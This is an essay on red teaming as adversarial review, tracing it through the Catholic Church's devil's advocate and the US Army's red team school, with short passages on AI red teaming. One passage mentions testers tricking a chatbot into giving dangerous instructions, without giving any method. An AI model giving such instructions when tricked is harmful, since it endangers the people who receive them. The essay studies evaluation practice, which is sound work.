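# Red teaming as adversarial review: from the devil's advocate and the US Army to AI evaluation

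## What red teaming is and the two forms it takes

Red teaming means appointing people to challenge an organisation's own plans, assumptions or systems, to find weaknesses before an enemy, a competitor or an accident exposes them. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and companies use it, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have recently adopted the name for much of their safety testing. The appointed group is called the red team, and the people whose plan or system it challenges are called the blue team, such as the staff officers who wrote a war plan or the engineers who defend a computer network.

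The Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, set out a usefully broad definition in its 2003 study *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities*. An enterprise sets up a red team to challenge its own plans, programmes and assumptions. The challenge is deliberate, which separates red teaming from ordinary management tools such as efficiency drives, although the board admitted that the boundary is not sharp. Because the organisation must also commission the challenge, a university scientist who publishes a criticism of a missile programme is not a red team, however good the criticism; the board called such help "free red teaming". Members can come from inside or outside the organisation, serve for one task or for years, and work on anything from national strategy to the training of a single unit.

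### Three types of red team

The board sorted red teams by role. Surrogate adversaries stand in for an enemy or competitor. At the US Army's National Training Center, for example, an "opposing force" fights visiting units with the tactics and equipment the army expects of a real enemy.

Devil's advocates criticise an organisation's assumptions, strategies and plans, and sometimes offer alternatives. The name began as the nickname of a Catholic Church official who argued against proposed saints. The board's example was a 1998 commission, chaired by Donald Rumsfeld, on the ballistic missile threat to the United States. The commissioners examined the same data as the intelligence agencies, identified other ways a hostile state might build missiles, and came to different conclusions about the threat. The board credited them with weakening the influence of standard intelligence assessments, which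 mostly extrapolated from weapons that analysts had already seen. Congress created the commission, so it fits the definition only if the "enterprise" is the US government as a whole. The board's praise also calls for caution, because by 2003 Rumsfeld was Secretary of Defense and the board addressed its recommendations to him.

The remaining type covers other sources of independent judgment, chiefly advisory boards whose members have often held senior posts in industry or government. The Defense Science Board is itself one. These boards fit the definition imperfectly, since they can act as a sounding board without challenging anyone. Most of the argument about red teaming concerns the surrogate adversary and the devil's advocate.

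### Adversary emulation and adversarial review

Those two roles correspond to two activities. In adversary emulation, the red team acts as an enemy or attacker would, to find weaknesses in a force or system. In adversarial review, it criticises the reasoning and assumptions behind a plan or claim. Both are called red teaming, and people who have done one often think they have done the other.

An invented case shows the difference. An army plans to supply a brigade through a port in an allied country. The brigade needs 300 tonnes a day, and the planners arrange trucks for 400. A red team playing the enemy raids the convoys, mines a bridge and jams the radios, but it never stops more than a quarter of the traffic, so the brigade still gets enough. The planners add a second river crossing and mark the plan as tested. But every run of the exercise began with the port open, because the exercise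 took its starting conditions from the plan, and the plan assumed the ally's consent. Another red team, working at a desk, asks what evidence the planners had for that assumption. They had a letter from a minister whose government has since lost an election, and the new government has promised its voters to stay out of the war. If it closes the port, no supplies will reach the brigade by this route, however well the convoys can defend themselves.

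The first team might have found this if the rules had let it threaten or bribe the ally. But in this story the ally withdraws for its own reasons, and a team whose task is to think up enemy moves has little reason to consider that possibility. The desk reviewers have a similar weakness, because they can't learn from reading a plan how long a mined bridge will really hold up a convoy.

Gerber (2026), in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, makes the same distinction from experience. Gerber argues that war games reveal flaws in how a plan would be carried out, while reviewing assumptions reveals flaws in how planners conceived it. A plan can therefore do well in a game while resting on false beliefs about partner forces, logistics or political limits. Gerber served in 2012–2013 on the red team of US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East and Afghanistan.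 In 2013 the command's plans assumed that Afghan forces could keep the Taliban from retaking control after the international mission ended, and that the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, would soon fall. The red team disputed both assumptions. The planners acknowledged the alternatives, but they had no procedure for turning them into formal contingency plans and were not required to show them to decision-makers. The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024. This account comes from a member of the team, and two correct challenges don't show how many of its others were wrong. Still, the case closely resembles the invented one, because a simulated Taliban attack on a planning map would not have settled whether the Afghan army would fight.

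*Seven Reflections of a Red Commander*, a Center for International Maritime Security essay on playing the adversary in war games, holds that a red team emulating an adversary must fight in the adversary's style and must sometimes understand blue as well as blue understands itself. Red teams often fail at the first of these. The Defense Science Board listed among the usual causes of failure a red team that mirrors its own side instead of capturing the adversary's culture.

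The two forms overlap in practice. The Missile Defense Agency, which develops American defences against ballistic missiles, ran some red teams that worked out what decoys and other countermeasures an enemy might build, mostly without talking to blue. It also tried red teams that looked for weaknesses in the defensive system itself and examined blue's assumptions about the threat as closely as the system's capabilities. This second approach needed a constant and detailed exchange of information with blue, and the board's impression was that the agency had found it hard to sustain. This suggests a practical reason why review is rarer than its advocates would like, which is that reviewers need blue to share its reasoning, while a team imitating an enemy can work at a distance.

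In AI red teaming, people or programs try to make an AI system behave in harmful, wrong or insecure ways. It is mainly a form of emulation. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) object that the practice has shrunk from an exercise in critical thinking to a search for flaws in individual models. They would start much earlier, by asking, for example, whether a given problem needs AI at all. A tester who tricks a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions has found a weakness in the chatbot, but it takes review to judge whether the developer had good grounds for believing the system safe.

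### Groupthink and rank

When an organisation appoints someone to disagree, its members usually have doubts already but don't voice them. One reason is groupthink, the tendency of a cohesive group to suppress doubts in order to keep agreement. The psychologist Irving Janis popularised the term in the 1970s. Groupthink doesn't require threats. Members value the group and take each other's silence for agreement, so each withholds a reservation that several may share.

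Rank can silence even people who feel no warmth towards the group. A junior officer may keep quiet because a superior controls the next posting. The Defense Science Board observed that junior people are uneasy about disagreeing with senior people in groups of three or more, and sometimes one on one. It gave the example of an engineer on a red team who has to challenge the chief engineer they used to work for and will work for again once the team disbands.

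The board's historical example is the Japanese plan for the battle of Midway. On 1 May 1942 the headquarters of Japan's Combined Fleet began four days of war games on the operation. Rear Admiral Ugaki, who presided, overruled the umpires when their decisions went against the Japanese side. When someone asked what the main carrier force would do if American carriers appeared on its flank, the reply was vague. Nobody prepared for that event, which happened in the battle a month later. Many officers from the operational forces left dissatisfied, especially with the low estimate of the enemy, but did not speak up. The board took this account from a book that two Japanese naval officers published after the war, so hindsight may have exaggerated the officers' doubts. Hindsight is less likely to explain the report that Ugaki overruled the umpires. Because he would not let the simulated enemy win,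 Japan gained little from including one.

Some commanders have designed exercises to reduce the effect of rank on dissent. *Toward a History-Based Doctrine for Wargaming* (Caffrey, 2000) describes how Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the Prussian general staff, took War College students to a likely invasion route and asked each for a plan of battle, in ascending order of rank. Had the most senior spoken first, few would have contradicted him. Once they had agreed on a plan, Moltke split the party into two equal sides, gave the invading army to the highest-ranking general present after himself, and had them fight it out on a map. The exercise therefore drew out dissent before it tested the plan against an opponent. Kaiser Wilhelm II later continued these trips but announced his own plan at the start. Everyone wanted to be on his team, and his side always won.

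### Where the name comes from

A popular story traces the term "red team" to these same Prussian games. In the usual version, which Majumdar and colleagues repeat, the Prussian army adopted *Kriegsspiel* ("war game") in 1812, blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy, and the colours have kept their meaning ever since.

Georg Leopold von Reisswitz presented a war game to the Prussian king in 1812, played on a costly purpose-built table. Officers played his son's version on ordinary military maps, and Henning (2021), in *"Game on!" A research project on the Prussian Kriegsspiel*, dates its introduction into the army to 1824. The pieces were red and blue, but what the colours stood for is less certain. Schuurman (2019), in *A Game of Contexts*, recounts an example that the Prussian officer Jakob Meckel published in 1873, in which three red infantry platoons attack two blue platoons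 in a strong defensive position. The colours mark the two sides without giving either a nationality, and in most games both sides consisted of Prussian officers in training. Some of the 18 rulebooks Henning collected, from 1824 to 1903, may still have made red the foreigner, but Meckel's example is evidence against the claim that the colours had this fixed meaning from the start.

By the Cold War, "red" clearly meant the enemy. The RAND Corporation, which ran simulations for the US military, used red for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. The US Naval War College also called the Soviet side "Red", and Rosenberg wrote in *Being "Red"* about how difficult it was to play that side. The expression "red team" dates from the early 1960s, and even then it had a second use. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, had a red team and a blue team argue over which company should receive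 an aircraft contract. Playing the enemy is therefore at least as old a use of the name as criticising an argument, which complicates the complaint that AI developers have abandoned the original purpose of red teaming.

### Requirements and evidence

A red team of either form has three requirements. It must be independent of the people whose work it challenges, so that they cannot steer its findings. Its members must be able to dissent without being punished, which usually requires top cover, meaning a senior leader who protects the team and makes sure others consider its findings. Its role must also be limited to advice, so the commander or executive in charge makes the decision and may reject everything the red team has said after giving it a fair hearing.

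Red teaming is popular, but it is hard to show that it improves decisions. In forwarding a study that recommended more red teaming, the chairman of the Defense Science Board called the Defense Department's record with it "mixed at best". One programme in the study illustrates the difficulty. For over a decade, the missile defence organisations asked small groups of young officers and civilians to devise ways to defeat American missile defences. The members were recent engineering graduates with no access to secret information. They completed more than a dozen missions, and some of the devices they built worked in flight tests. The teams found weaknesses, but the board could not tell whether their work had much effect on the missile defence programme.

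The available evidence addresses different parts of the question. Institutional records show that an office of challenge existed and what it did, and doctrine shows what experienced practitioners believe a red team needs, but neither includes a comparison group. Psychologists have run controlled experiments comparing groups with an appointed dissenter to groups without one, though in conditions far simpler than a war or a product launch. Case histories involve real stakes, but people mostly write them after a disaster, when it is easy to name the question that someone should have asked. For AI, there are studies of red teams at work, which tend to count the flaws that testers find, and more recently there are published reviews in which outsiders examine a developer's own case that its system is safe.

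## The devil's advocate in the Catholic Church

When the Catholic Church canonises someone, it declares that the person is in heaven and that Catholics everywhere may venerate them as a saint. An earlier step, beatification, permits more local veneration and confers the title "Blessed". The Church had an official in Rome raise objections at both stages to keep the unworthy from being honoured. This official, the Promoter of the Faith, was popularly known as the devil's advocate. Church lawyers recorded his powers in great detail, so it is fairly easy to see how the Church built challenge into its decisions.

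### When the office began

Popular accounts date the office to the 11th, 13th or 16th century, and reference works also disagree. The Catholic Encyclopedia's article *Promotor Fidei* gives 7 April 1708, while *Advocatus Diaboli* (Burtsell, 1907), in the same encyclopedia, puts the first formal mention under Pope Leo X, who reigned from 1513 to 1521. Most of the confusion arises because the office grew slowly out of an older one, as Gray (2015) shows in *The Evolution of the Promoter of the Faith in Causes of Beatification*. Gray is a canon lawyer who worked in the Vatican department that handles proposed saints.

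In the 13th century, church judges began to investigate crimes without waiting for a private accuser. This made the judge look like the accuser too, which went against an old principle that a trial needs an accuser, a defendant and an impartial judge. Bishops and kings solved the problem by appointing a prosecutor, the *promotor fiscalis*. The Church examined proposed saints through a similar inquiry, in which a representative called the postulator argued for the candidate. But Gray finds nobody appointed to argue against the candidate in the 13th century, let alone the 11th. The earliest trace of such a role dates from 1436, when a bishop at the Council of Basel wanted to hear from a "procurator of the faith" before the council finished discussing Peter of Luxemburg. In 1519 Leo X ordered the bishop of Cremona to summon the promoter of the faith when witnesses testified about Lorenzo Giustiniani.

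The 16th-century date for the office usually refers to Pope Sixtus V. In January 1588 (1587 in some accounts), he reorganised the Vatican's departments and created the Congregation of Rites, a body of cardinals responsible for worship and canonisation. His decree provided for five cardinals but no promoter, so he founded the department where the promoter later worked rather than the office itself. Within a few years the *promotor fiscalis* regularly took part in its cases, and by 1595 officials were describing him as the adversary of the parties.

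In 1630 Urban VIII required the promoter to write down the difficulties in every case, and in January 1631 he appointed Antonio Cerri as the first permanent Promoter of the Faith. Cerri could draft the questions for witnesses, read all the evidence and object on points of fact or law. The encyclopedia's date of 1708 marks a later change, when Clement XI began to separate the post from that of criminal prosecutor. Some churchmen had thought it improper for the official who punished criminals to examine candidates for sainthood.

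### How a cause was argued before 1983

The Church calls the case for a proposed saint a "cause". It began locally, when supporters of the candidate appointed a postulator. He gave the bishop's court a list of favourable witnesses and statements for them to address. The promoter, acting through a local deputy, wrote the questions. Under the code of church law that took effect in the early 20th century, the questions had to be brief, factual and not leading. The promoter also called witnesses whom the postulator had left out, beginning with people who had known the candidate well.

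The court sent its record to Rome, where an advocate for the cause prepared a dossier called the *positio*, containing a summary of the evidence and the argument for the candidate. The promoter replied with written objections, the *animadversiones*. Suppose witnesses praised a nun's patience, but the promoter found letters in which she raged at her superior. He would cite the letters and might add that the local court had failed to question the superior. The advocate had to answer in writing, perhaps by showing that she wrote the letters before she took her vows. The cardinals received the dossier, the objections and the answers, then voted on whether the cause should go forward. If it did, Rome ordered another inquiry, this time under the pope's authority.

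Next the Congregation debated, over three meetings, whether the candidate had practised the Christian virtues to a heroic degree. Advisers called consultors voted at the early meetings, and at the last the cardinals voted too, with the pope presiding. A cause could pass from one meeting to the next only if a majority of the consultors agreed that the advocate had satisfactorily answered the difficulties the promoter had raised.

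The alleged miracles went through the same sequence, with opinions from two physicians, one chosen by the postulator and one by the Congregation. After a last vote on whether it was safe to proceed, the pope decided whether to beatify the candidate. Canonisation required further miracles and meetings. No candidate had a right to canonisation, and the pope could decline even when every vote had gone in the candidate's favour. Paul VI shortened this procedure in 1969 by merging the local and papal inquiries.

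Prospero Lambertini did the promoter's work for twenty years. Clement XI appointed him deputy promoter in 1708 and promoter in 1712, and he held the post until 1728. His treatise on the history, theology and law of canonisation, *De servorum Dei beatificatione et beatorum canonizatione*, first appeared in 1734. John Paul II (1983) wrote in *Divinus Perfectionis Magister* that the Congregation had used the treatise as its rule for almost two centuries.

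Lambertini became Pope Benedict XIV in 1740. A year later, having heard that poorly trained or careless judges were wrongly annulling marriages, he created the "defender of the bond", an official who argues that a disputed marriage is valid. He evidently thought an appointed opponent was worth having. His opinion carries some weight because he had served as devil's advocate himself, but for the same reason he was not a neutral judge of the role's value.

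A promoter did not have to oppose every candidate to the end. In 1610 the official acting as promoter told Paul V that he had nothing to say against the case for Charles Borromeo. His duty was to look for serious objections, and the Church did not expect him to invent any. Gray's history describes promoters' powers but gives no count of the causes that failed because of them, which would be the most direct evidence of their effect.

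### The 1983 reform

On 25 January 1983, John Paul II issued the law that changed the office. He cited progress in historical scholarship and bishops' requests for a simpler process. The Church had been moving in this direction since 1930, when Pius XI set up a historical section for old causes. A procedure modelled on a trial had little testimony to examine once every witness was dead, and historians were better at judging documents.

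Under the new law the central figure is the *relator*, an official of the Congregation who studies the cause and prepares the dossier, or *positio*, with an outside collaborator. The *positio* is supposed to meet the standards of critical history, so its author must address evidence both for and against the candidate. The relator is responsible for a balanced account, whereas previously an advocate wrote the case and the promoter attacked it.

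The office of promoter still exists, and its holder is also called the Prelate Theologian. He helps the theologians examine disputed questions, chairs their meeting, votes in it and reports on it. The cardinals and bishops receive his written conclusions, and he attends their meeting as an expert without a vote. The cardinal in charge may also appoint an extra promoter for a particular cause. In the dioceses, a "promoter of justice" has taken over much of what the promoter's deputies used to do. The pope alone still makes the final decision.

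John Paul II therefore did not abolish the office, though many writers say he did. In May 2024, CNA (2024), a Catholic news agency, interviewed the serving promoter, Monsignor Alberto Royo Mejía. Yet *Protestant Competition is Good for Saints* (Barro and McCleary, 2017), an economic study of canonisation, states that John Paul II "eliminated" the devil's advocate. The role did change. Gray points out that the law no longer explicitly requires any promoter to oppose a cause. Gray considers the adversarial exchange much weaker than before and would like the Church to keep using it.

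Opponents can still testify, because the bishop must hear witnesses besides those whom the postulator proposes. Before Mother Teresa's beatification in 2003, Church officials interviewed Christopher Hitchens, an atheist writer and one of her best-known critics. Hitchens believed his own objections, so this was authentic dissent, whereas a promoter objected because it was his job. But a witness only gives testimony, while a promoter under the old rules could read the entire file, ask for more witnesses and demand a written reply. Hitchens did not persuade the Church, and Pope Francis canonised Mother Teresa in 2016, but that outcome shows little about how carefully officials weighed his evidence.

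### Did a weaker promoter produce more saints?

Writers on red teaming often treat 1983 as a natural experiment. David Priess, reviewing Micah Zenko's book *Red Team* in Skeptic's *Advocatus Diaboli* (2015), wrote that John Paul II abolished the post and beatifications and canonisations then "skyrocketed". According to Priess, there were more of each under him than under all previous popes combined.

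Barro and McCleary counted the people each pope beatified and canonised from 1590 onwards, leaving out martyrs. Dividing their counts by the popes' time in office gives these yearly rates:

| Popes | Years in office | Beatified | Beatified per year | Canonised | Canonised per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 popes, 1590–1922 | 325.9 | 152 | 0.5 | 84 | 0.3 |
| Pius XI to Paul VI, 1922–1978 | 56.4 | 107 | 1.9 | 80 | 1.4 |
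| John Paul II, 1978–2005 | 26.5 | 319 | 12.0 | 80 | 3.0 |
| Benedict XVI, 2005–2013 | 7.9 | 92 | 11.7 | 42 | 5.3 |
| Francis, 2013–2016 only | 3.8 | 35 | 9.2 | 33 | 8.7 |

On these figures, Priess is right about beatifications, at least since 1590, because John Paul II beatified 319 people and his predecessors 259. But he is wrong about canonisations, as John Paul II canonised 80 people and his predecessors 164.

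The totals usually given in the press are far larger. Christian Century's *Data bite* reports a Vatican official's count of 483 saints and 1,345 people beatified under John Paul II. Martyrs must account for most of the difference, since popes often honour them in large groups and a martyr needs no miracle to be beatified. In 2013, for example, Francis canonised 813 people of Otranto whom an Ottoman force had killed in 1480. Such totals are a poor measure of how closely anyone examined individual lives.

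The table also gives reason to doubt that the reform explains the rise in canonisations. The rate rose more than fivefold after 1922, when the promoter still had his full powers to object, and roughly doubled under John Paul II. Beatifications increased more sharply under him, by a factor of about six. But he had been pope for more than four years when he changed the law, and counts by reign cannot show whether the increase began before or after the change.

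Several other changes could have produced the same increase. Barro, McCleary and McQuoid (2010), in *Economics of Sainthood*, note that the 1983 reforms also cut the number of miracles from two to one at each stage. A candidate who had one accepted miracle but lacked a second could now go forward, even if officials examined the cause as strictly as before. The Church also reduced the wait after a candidate's death from fifty years to five. These changes and the weakening of the promoter all tend to raise the numbers, so a simple comparison cannot separate their effects.

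The popes' own preferences also mattered. After adjusting for the number of Catholics in each region and other factors, Barro and McCleary found that John Paul II beatified seven times as many people as earlier popes and canonised four times as many. Benedict XVI, working under much the same rules, beatified four times as many as the popes before John Paul II, but his canonisations were within the normal range. They were numerous mainly because the number of people beatified but not yet canonised had grown from 105 when John Paul II took office to 344 when Benedict did.

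Barro and McCleary's favoured explanation is that popes name more saints to compete where Protestant churches are winning converts, especially in Latin America. They estimate that this competition raised beatifications by as much as half in some cases, far short of a sixfold increase. *Martyrs of Latin America, 1854-2022* (McCleary and Barro, 2022), a later study that includes martyrs, reports 3.5 Latin American beatifications a year under John Paul II, 3.4 under Benedict and 5.0 under Francis. The promoter's role had not weakened further by Francis's time, so this last increase must have another cause.

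The weaker promoter and the higher number of saints may instead both have resulted from papal policy, since a pope who wanted more saints, from more countries, had good reason to simplify the procedure. In that case, the promoter's loss of powers may have contributed a great deal to the increase or almost nothing. I find it plausible that it contributed something, because in the early 20th century one promoter and one deputy wrote the objections for every cause in Rome, and that alone must have slowed the process.

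Even a reliable estimate of the promoter's effect on the number of canonisations would not show whether the office improved the Church's decisions. Weakening the promoters would raise the number whether they had mostly stopped unworthy candidates or mostly delayed worthy ones. To distinguish between these cases, a researcher would need to know how many canonisations were mistaken before and after 1983, but there is no independent way to determine whether a person is in heaven.

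### Independence, protection and advice

The old office meets the three requirements of a red team fairly well. The promoter was independent of the candidate's supporters, who neither chose him nor controlled what he saw. He was less independent of the Church, because the pope appointed him and, from 1631, had to choose him from the consistorial advocates, a college of lawyers at the papal court. By 1678 only members of that college could represent candidates before the Congregation, so both sides of the argument came from the same small group of lawyers.

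The promoter's right to dissent had unusually strong protection. The law required him to object whatever he privately thought of the candidate, so his colleagues had little reason to see his objections as disloyal. Burtsell notes that no important act in a cause was valid unless the promoter was present, so they could not bypass him by meeting without him. Lambertini's rise to the papacy suggests that years of objecting did not harm his career, though this is only one case. Psychologists have since tested whether such assigned dissent persuades people as well as authentic dissent.

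The promoter also gave advice and left the decision to others, and the pope could canonise a candidate whom the promoter had opposed. Yet his advice had more force than that of most red teams. Planners at US Central Command did not have to pass on their red team's alternatives. In Rome, the advocate had to answer the promoter in writing, and the cause could not move on until the consultors found the answers satisfactory. Under the 1983 law, the promoter chairs the theologians' meeting and votes in it, so he now helps to reach the judgment as well as giving advice.

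## How the US Army built and closed its red teams

The US Army built its red teams far faster than the Catholic Church built the promoter's office, and it dismantled most of the system within about twenty years. The Army set up its first organisation of this kind four years before the invasion of Iraq, although writers usually trace the effort to American mistakes there. Documents from the time support part of that account.

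### Before the school

In 1999 the Army's Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC), which runs the Army's schools and writes its doctrine, created an organisation called Red Franchise. According to the Defense Science Board, its main task was to describe the conditions in which American forces might have to fight over the next two decades. The Army could prepare for one known enemy during the Cold War, but it now wanted forces that could deal with many possible ones, so it needed a description of future conflict that did not depend on a particular opponent. Red Franchise also described threats for war games and wrote instructions for the opposing forces at several training centres, so most of its work supported adversary emulation.

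TRADOC later added a separate group called Devil's Advocate, which reviewed training materials, lists of required equipment and ideas for new ways of fighting. It paid particular attention to the Future Combat System, a planned family of networked vehicles and weapons. This was adversarial review, so by September 2003 TRADOC had an organisation for each form of red teaming. The board described both groups' duties but gave no example of a plan or programme that either had changed.

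Other parts of the Defense Department had red teams before the Iraq war. Since the early 1970s a Navy programme had looked for weaknesses in American missile submarines that the Soviet Union might exploit. In June 2001 a Pentagon office set up the Defense Adaptive Red Team to criticise new concepts for joint operations.

The board published its study in September 2003, six months after the invasion of Iraq, and gave two reasons for wanting more red teams. Terrorist groups and hostile states were harder to spy on than the Soviet Union had been, and red teams could make up for some of the missing intelligence by working out an enemy's options. The board also feared complacency. It wrote of "the force that triumphed in Operation Iraqi Freedom" and warned that an organisation may find it hardest to change just after a great success.

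The board's most urgent recommendation concerned what other countries would learn from watching the Americans fight in Afghanistan and Iraq. It proposed two red teams for each of about six countries or armed groups, one to work out the strategic response and the other the tactical one. It also wanted a guide to good practice and courses and research on red teaming at military colleges, with successful red teamers as instructors. But it doubted that formal arrangements would be enough, and expected a change in an organisation's culture to matter much more than "putting someone in charge".

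### How much Iraq explains

Gerber gives the usual account, in which commanders reviewed their planning failures after the invasion of Iraq. They had overestimated the Iraqi security forces, underestimated the rise of sectarian violence, and not foreseen that purging members of Saddam Hussein's Baath party could feed an insurgency. They turned to red teaming to avoid repeating such mistakes.

Hoffman (2020), a business author who graduated from the Army's red team school, gives a similar account in *U.S. Army Moves To Close Red Teaming University*. According to Hoffman, a "lessons-learned team" at the Pentagon blamed unchallenged assumptions, neglect of contrary evidence and arrogance after past success, and the Army founded the school in response. Hoffman does not name the team or quote its findings.

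The school's official name was the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies (UFMCS). According to its undated leaflet *Red Teaming*, the Army formed the school after recommendations from the Actionable Intelligence Task Force, which worked for the Army's chief of staff. Burlas (2004), in *Actionable Intelligence relies on every Soldier*, reported for the Army's news service that the task force began work in autumn 2003 and identified 127 problems from operations in Afghanistan and Iraq.

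But the problems the Army made public concerned gathering and moving information. *Statement by Lieutenant General Keith B. Alexander* (2004), the Army intelligence chief's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, sorts the lessons into four groups. Front-line units had too few drones and too few teams for gathering information from people. Soldiers' reports reached analysts late or not at all. Security rules kept units from using national intelligence, and analysis centres could not get the important intelligence to troops on the move. None of these lessons is about planners failing to question their assumptions, and Burlas's article does not mention red teams.

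A June 2005 report by the Association of the United States Army, a private body that supports the service, listed red teaming as a major initiative in actionable intelligence, according to a TRADOC booklet from about 2008. In *Seeing Red*, Gregory Fontenot (2005), the school's director, cited the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan as proof of how quickly enemies adapt, and warned that methods that had once worked could harden into "core rigidities". According to a 2010 summary of *Seeing Red*, Fontenot presented the school as the answer to gaps that the Defense Science Board had found: the Defense Department had no agreed description of what red teams should do and no way to assure their quality.

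The school therefore had at least two sources, the board's study and an intelligence reform that drew on Iraq. Gerber's version is a better explanation of why commanders later wanted red teams than of why the Army founded the school, because the first class began before the worst sectarian killing in Iraq, which followed the bombing of a Shia shrine in Samarra in February 2006.

### The school at Fort Leavenworth

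The Army's own publications give different dates for the school's founding. UFMCS's *Red Team Handbook* gives 2005, and the U.S. Army's *Red Team Education and Training* (2014) gives 2006. Gerber and Hoffman give 2004. A local newspaper report from May 2006, Richmeier's *Army pilot program graduates students*, supports the 2005 date. Richmeier wrote that the Army had established the school at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, in 2005 and that its pilot course had started in January 2006. The Army may have decided to create the school in 2004, but no class met that year.

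Hoffman calls the school's name "a clever cover" for its real purpose, but that purpose was not very secret, because Fontenot explained to Richmeier what a red team was on the day the first class graduated. The eighteen graduates came from the Army, Navy, Marines and Texas National Guard, and included civilian Army employees. They had discussed their reading in seminars instead of hearing lectures, and had questioned a panel on terrorism that included FBI staff and a former terrorist.

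By July 2009 the school had 228 graduates, according to UFMCS's *Red Team Overview Brief* (2009), and it offered four courses:

| Course | Length | How often | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Team Leader | 18 weeks | Twice a year | Full curriculum |
| "Stop-gap" Red Team Leader | 9 weeks | Every quarter | Leaders for units bound for Iraq or Afghanistan |
| Red Team Member | 6 weeks | Every quarter | Practical skills for serving on a team |
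| Critical thinking practitioner | 2 weeks | Up to seven times a year with travelling instructors, twice at the school | Introduction |

The early courses spent a lot of time on foreign cultures. General Peter Schoomaker, then the Army's chief of staff, said the aim was to escape the "gravitational pull" of Western military thought. The news story *Red Team U. creates critical thinkers* (2007) describes officers using anthropological research to consider how a population might see American actions. A UFMCS course page from 2013 lists non-Western theory, world religions and a week of practical work outside the classroom.

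The ninth version of the handbook, from about 2018, sets out four principles. The first is self-awareness and reflection, in which students examine the beliefs and experiences behind their decisions. The others are groupthink mitigation, cultural empathy (learning to see a situation as people from another culture would) and applied critical thinking, which covers testing the assumptions and arguments in a plan.

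The handbook opens with an invented planning meeting that goes smoothly and produces a plan that fails. One possible reason is that the most junior person knew of a problem but was afraid to contradict someone senior. One of the school's remedies was an exercise called "1-2-4-Whole Group". People think about a question alone, then discuss it in pairs, in fours and as a whole group, so a captain has put an idea into words before a colonel speaks. Moltke's rule that the lowest rank should speak first served the same purpose. Another exercise was the "premortem", in which planners imagine that their plan has failed and work out why.

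### Red teams in Army headquarters

TRADOC planned to give every division, corps and army headquarters a red team of three to five officers, starting in fiscal year 2009. A division team would have a lieutenant colonel and two majors. A corps, which commands several divisions, would get a colonel, a lieutenant colonel and three majors, and an army headquarters would get a colonel, two lieutenant colonels and a major. For brigades, which are smaller than divisions, the Army planned to train one planning officer and one intelligence officer instead of adding a team.

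The red team would work for the commander or chief of staff, not for the planners whose work it challenged. TRADOC wanted its leader to hold about the same rank as the main staff officers so that they could talk more easily. In principle, this gave the team independence and protection from above. But UFMCS described red teaming as a skill, not a career. The Army gave graduates a code, 7G for leaders and 7J for members, and they stayed in their own branches. A major who criticised a colonel's plan might therefore depend on officers much like that colonel for the next job.

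The 4th Infantry Division set up its own red team of three officers three months before it returned to Baghdad, without waiting for the official posts. Batschelet, Hafer and Runey (2007) describe the team in *Risking Critique*. Batschelet was the division's chief of staff, and Hafer and Runey served on the team. Nearly all the division's senior leaders had already fought in the region, and they wanted someone to challenge their biases and explain how Iraqis might interpret American actions. Batschelet, Hafer and Runey warn that red teaming sets off a staff's "antibodies", because criticism can look like poor teamwork, especially before the critics have earned trust. They wanted the whole staff to learn to red team so that the practice would not depend on three people.

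They wrote the article before they could know whether the team would help in Baghdad. TRADOC still quoted it in its booklet as evidence of a red team's value, along with praise from a brigadier general who had been chief of staff of the American-led corps in Iraq. TRADOC admitted that it was "difficult to quantify" what a team of three to five people added to a division or corps. The testimonials show that some senior officers found red teams useful to work with, which matters given the resistance to them, but they don't show that plans improved.

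### The school closes and the posts disappear

In October 2020 the school's director, Mark French, told Hoffman that the Army would stop funding it on 1 October 2021 and spend its $2.5 million on other priorities. French added that the Army and the Defense Department would then be unable to train red teamers. The Marine Corps had already closed its own red team school at Quantico. According to Gerber, the Army's school closed in 2021 without a designated successor, and some instruction remained scattered across service schools and online modules.

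The Army still had red team positions three years after the school that trained people for them closed. *Maximize Your Returns* (Oren, 2026) reports that an Army database listed 235 such positions on 5 September 2024 across the active Army, National Guard and Army Reserve, which together had more than 900,000 soldiers. Oren is a lieutenant colonel in the Army Reserve and used to manage its manpower requirements. The figure includes every position with the 7J code, whether or not a trained person filled it, and may omit leaders' positions if the Army still gave those a separate code.

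In September 2025 the Army formally removed red team posts from its divisions (Hendell, 2026, *Farewell to the US Army's Red Team*). Hendell thinks some units may still practise red teaming informally.

Gerber reports that many commands closed their standing adversarial review teams, which questioned the command's own reasoning, but kept "red cells" that imitate the enemy. I suspect red cells were easier to keep because they give planners an opponent to beat, whereas a review team may tell planners that they have misunderstood the problem.

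### Why the Army gave them up

Hoffman blamed President Trump, saying Trump had taken Pentagon money for a border wall and disliked analysis that challenged his thinking. Hoffman gives no document linking either of these to the decision about the school. Hoffman also runs a business that teaches red teaming, including to military commands, so has a commercial interest in how much the armed forces value it.

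A better-supported explanation is that the Army expected to fight different kinds of wars. Coffee or Die, an online magazine for military readers, reported in 2020 that the Army had also just decided to close its Asymmetric Warfare Group and Rapid Equipping Force. Both had used lessons from recent combat to prepare soldiers for unfamiliar threats. The Army said it was moving people and money towards preparing for Russia and China. Steven Bucci, a former special forces officer, told the magazine that the Army should rebalance without discarding what it had learned from smaller wars.

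Hendell gives a similar explanation in 2026 and adds two pressures inside the Army. In peacetime, a combat unit mostly recruits, trains and proves it is ready to deploy. These tasks have clear standards, so a red team has less to question than it would in Baghdad. Budget fights also favour adding units and posts, which Hendell considers intellectually easier than studying how an enemy thinks.

The Army's publicity fits this account. In 2014 the Army presented the school largely as a source of cultural empathy for forces assigned to particular regions, and that argument weakened as the Army turned away from counterinsurgency. But the Army needs to examine its assumptions just as much when it prepares for a war with Russia or China. No American officer now serving has fought such a war, and a plan for one may depend on allied ports, ammunition stocks and political decisions that no commander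 controls.

Gerber blames time pressure, limited resources and people's dislike of challenge, and concludes that "Red teaming didn't fail — it became inconvenient." The evidence that it became inconvenient is Gerber's experience at US Central Command, where even commanders who recognised the value of an uncomfortable analysis struggled to accept it. It is harder to establish that red teaming didn't fail. If planners could set a team's warnings aside without telling the commander, the team may have failed to improve decisions even when it was right.

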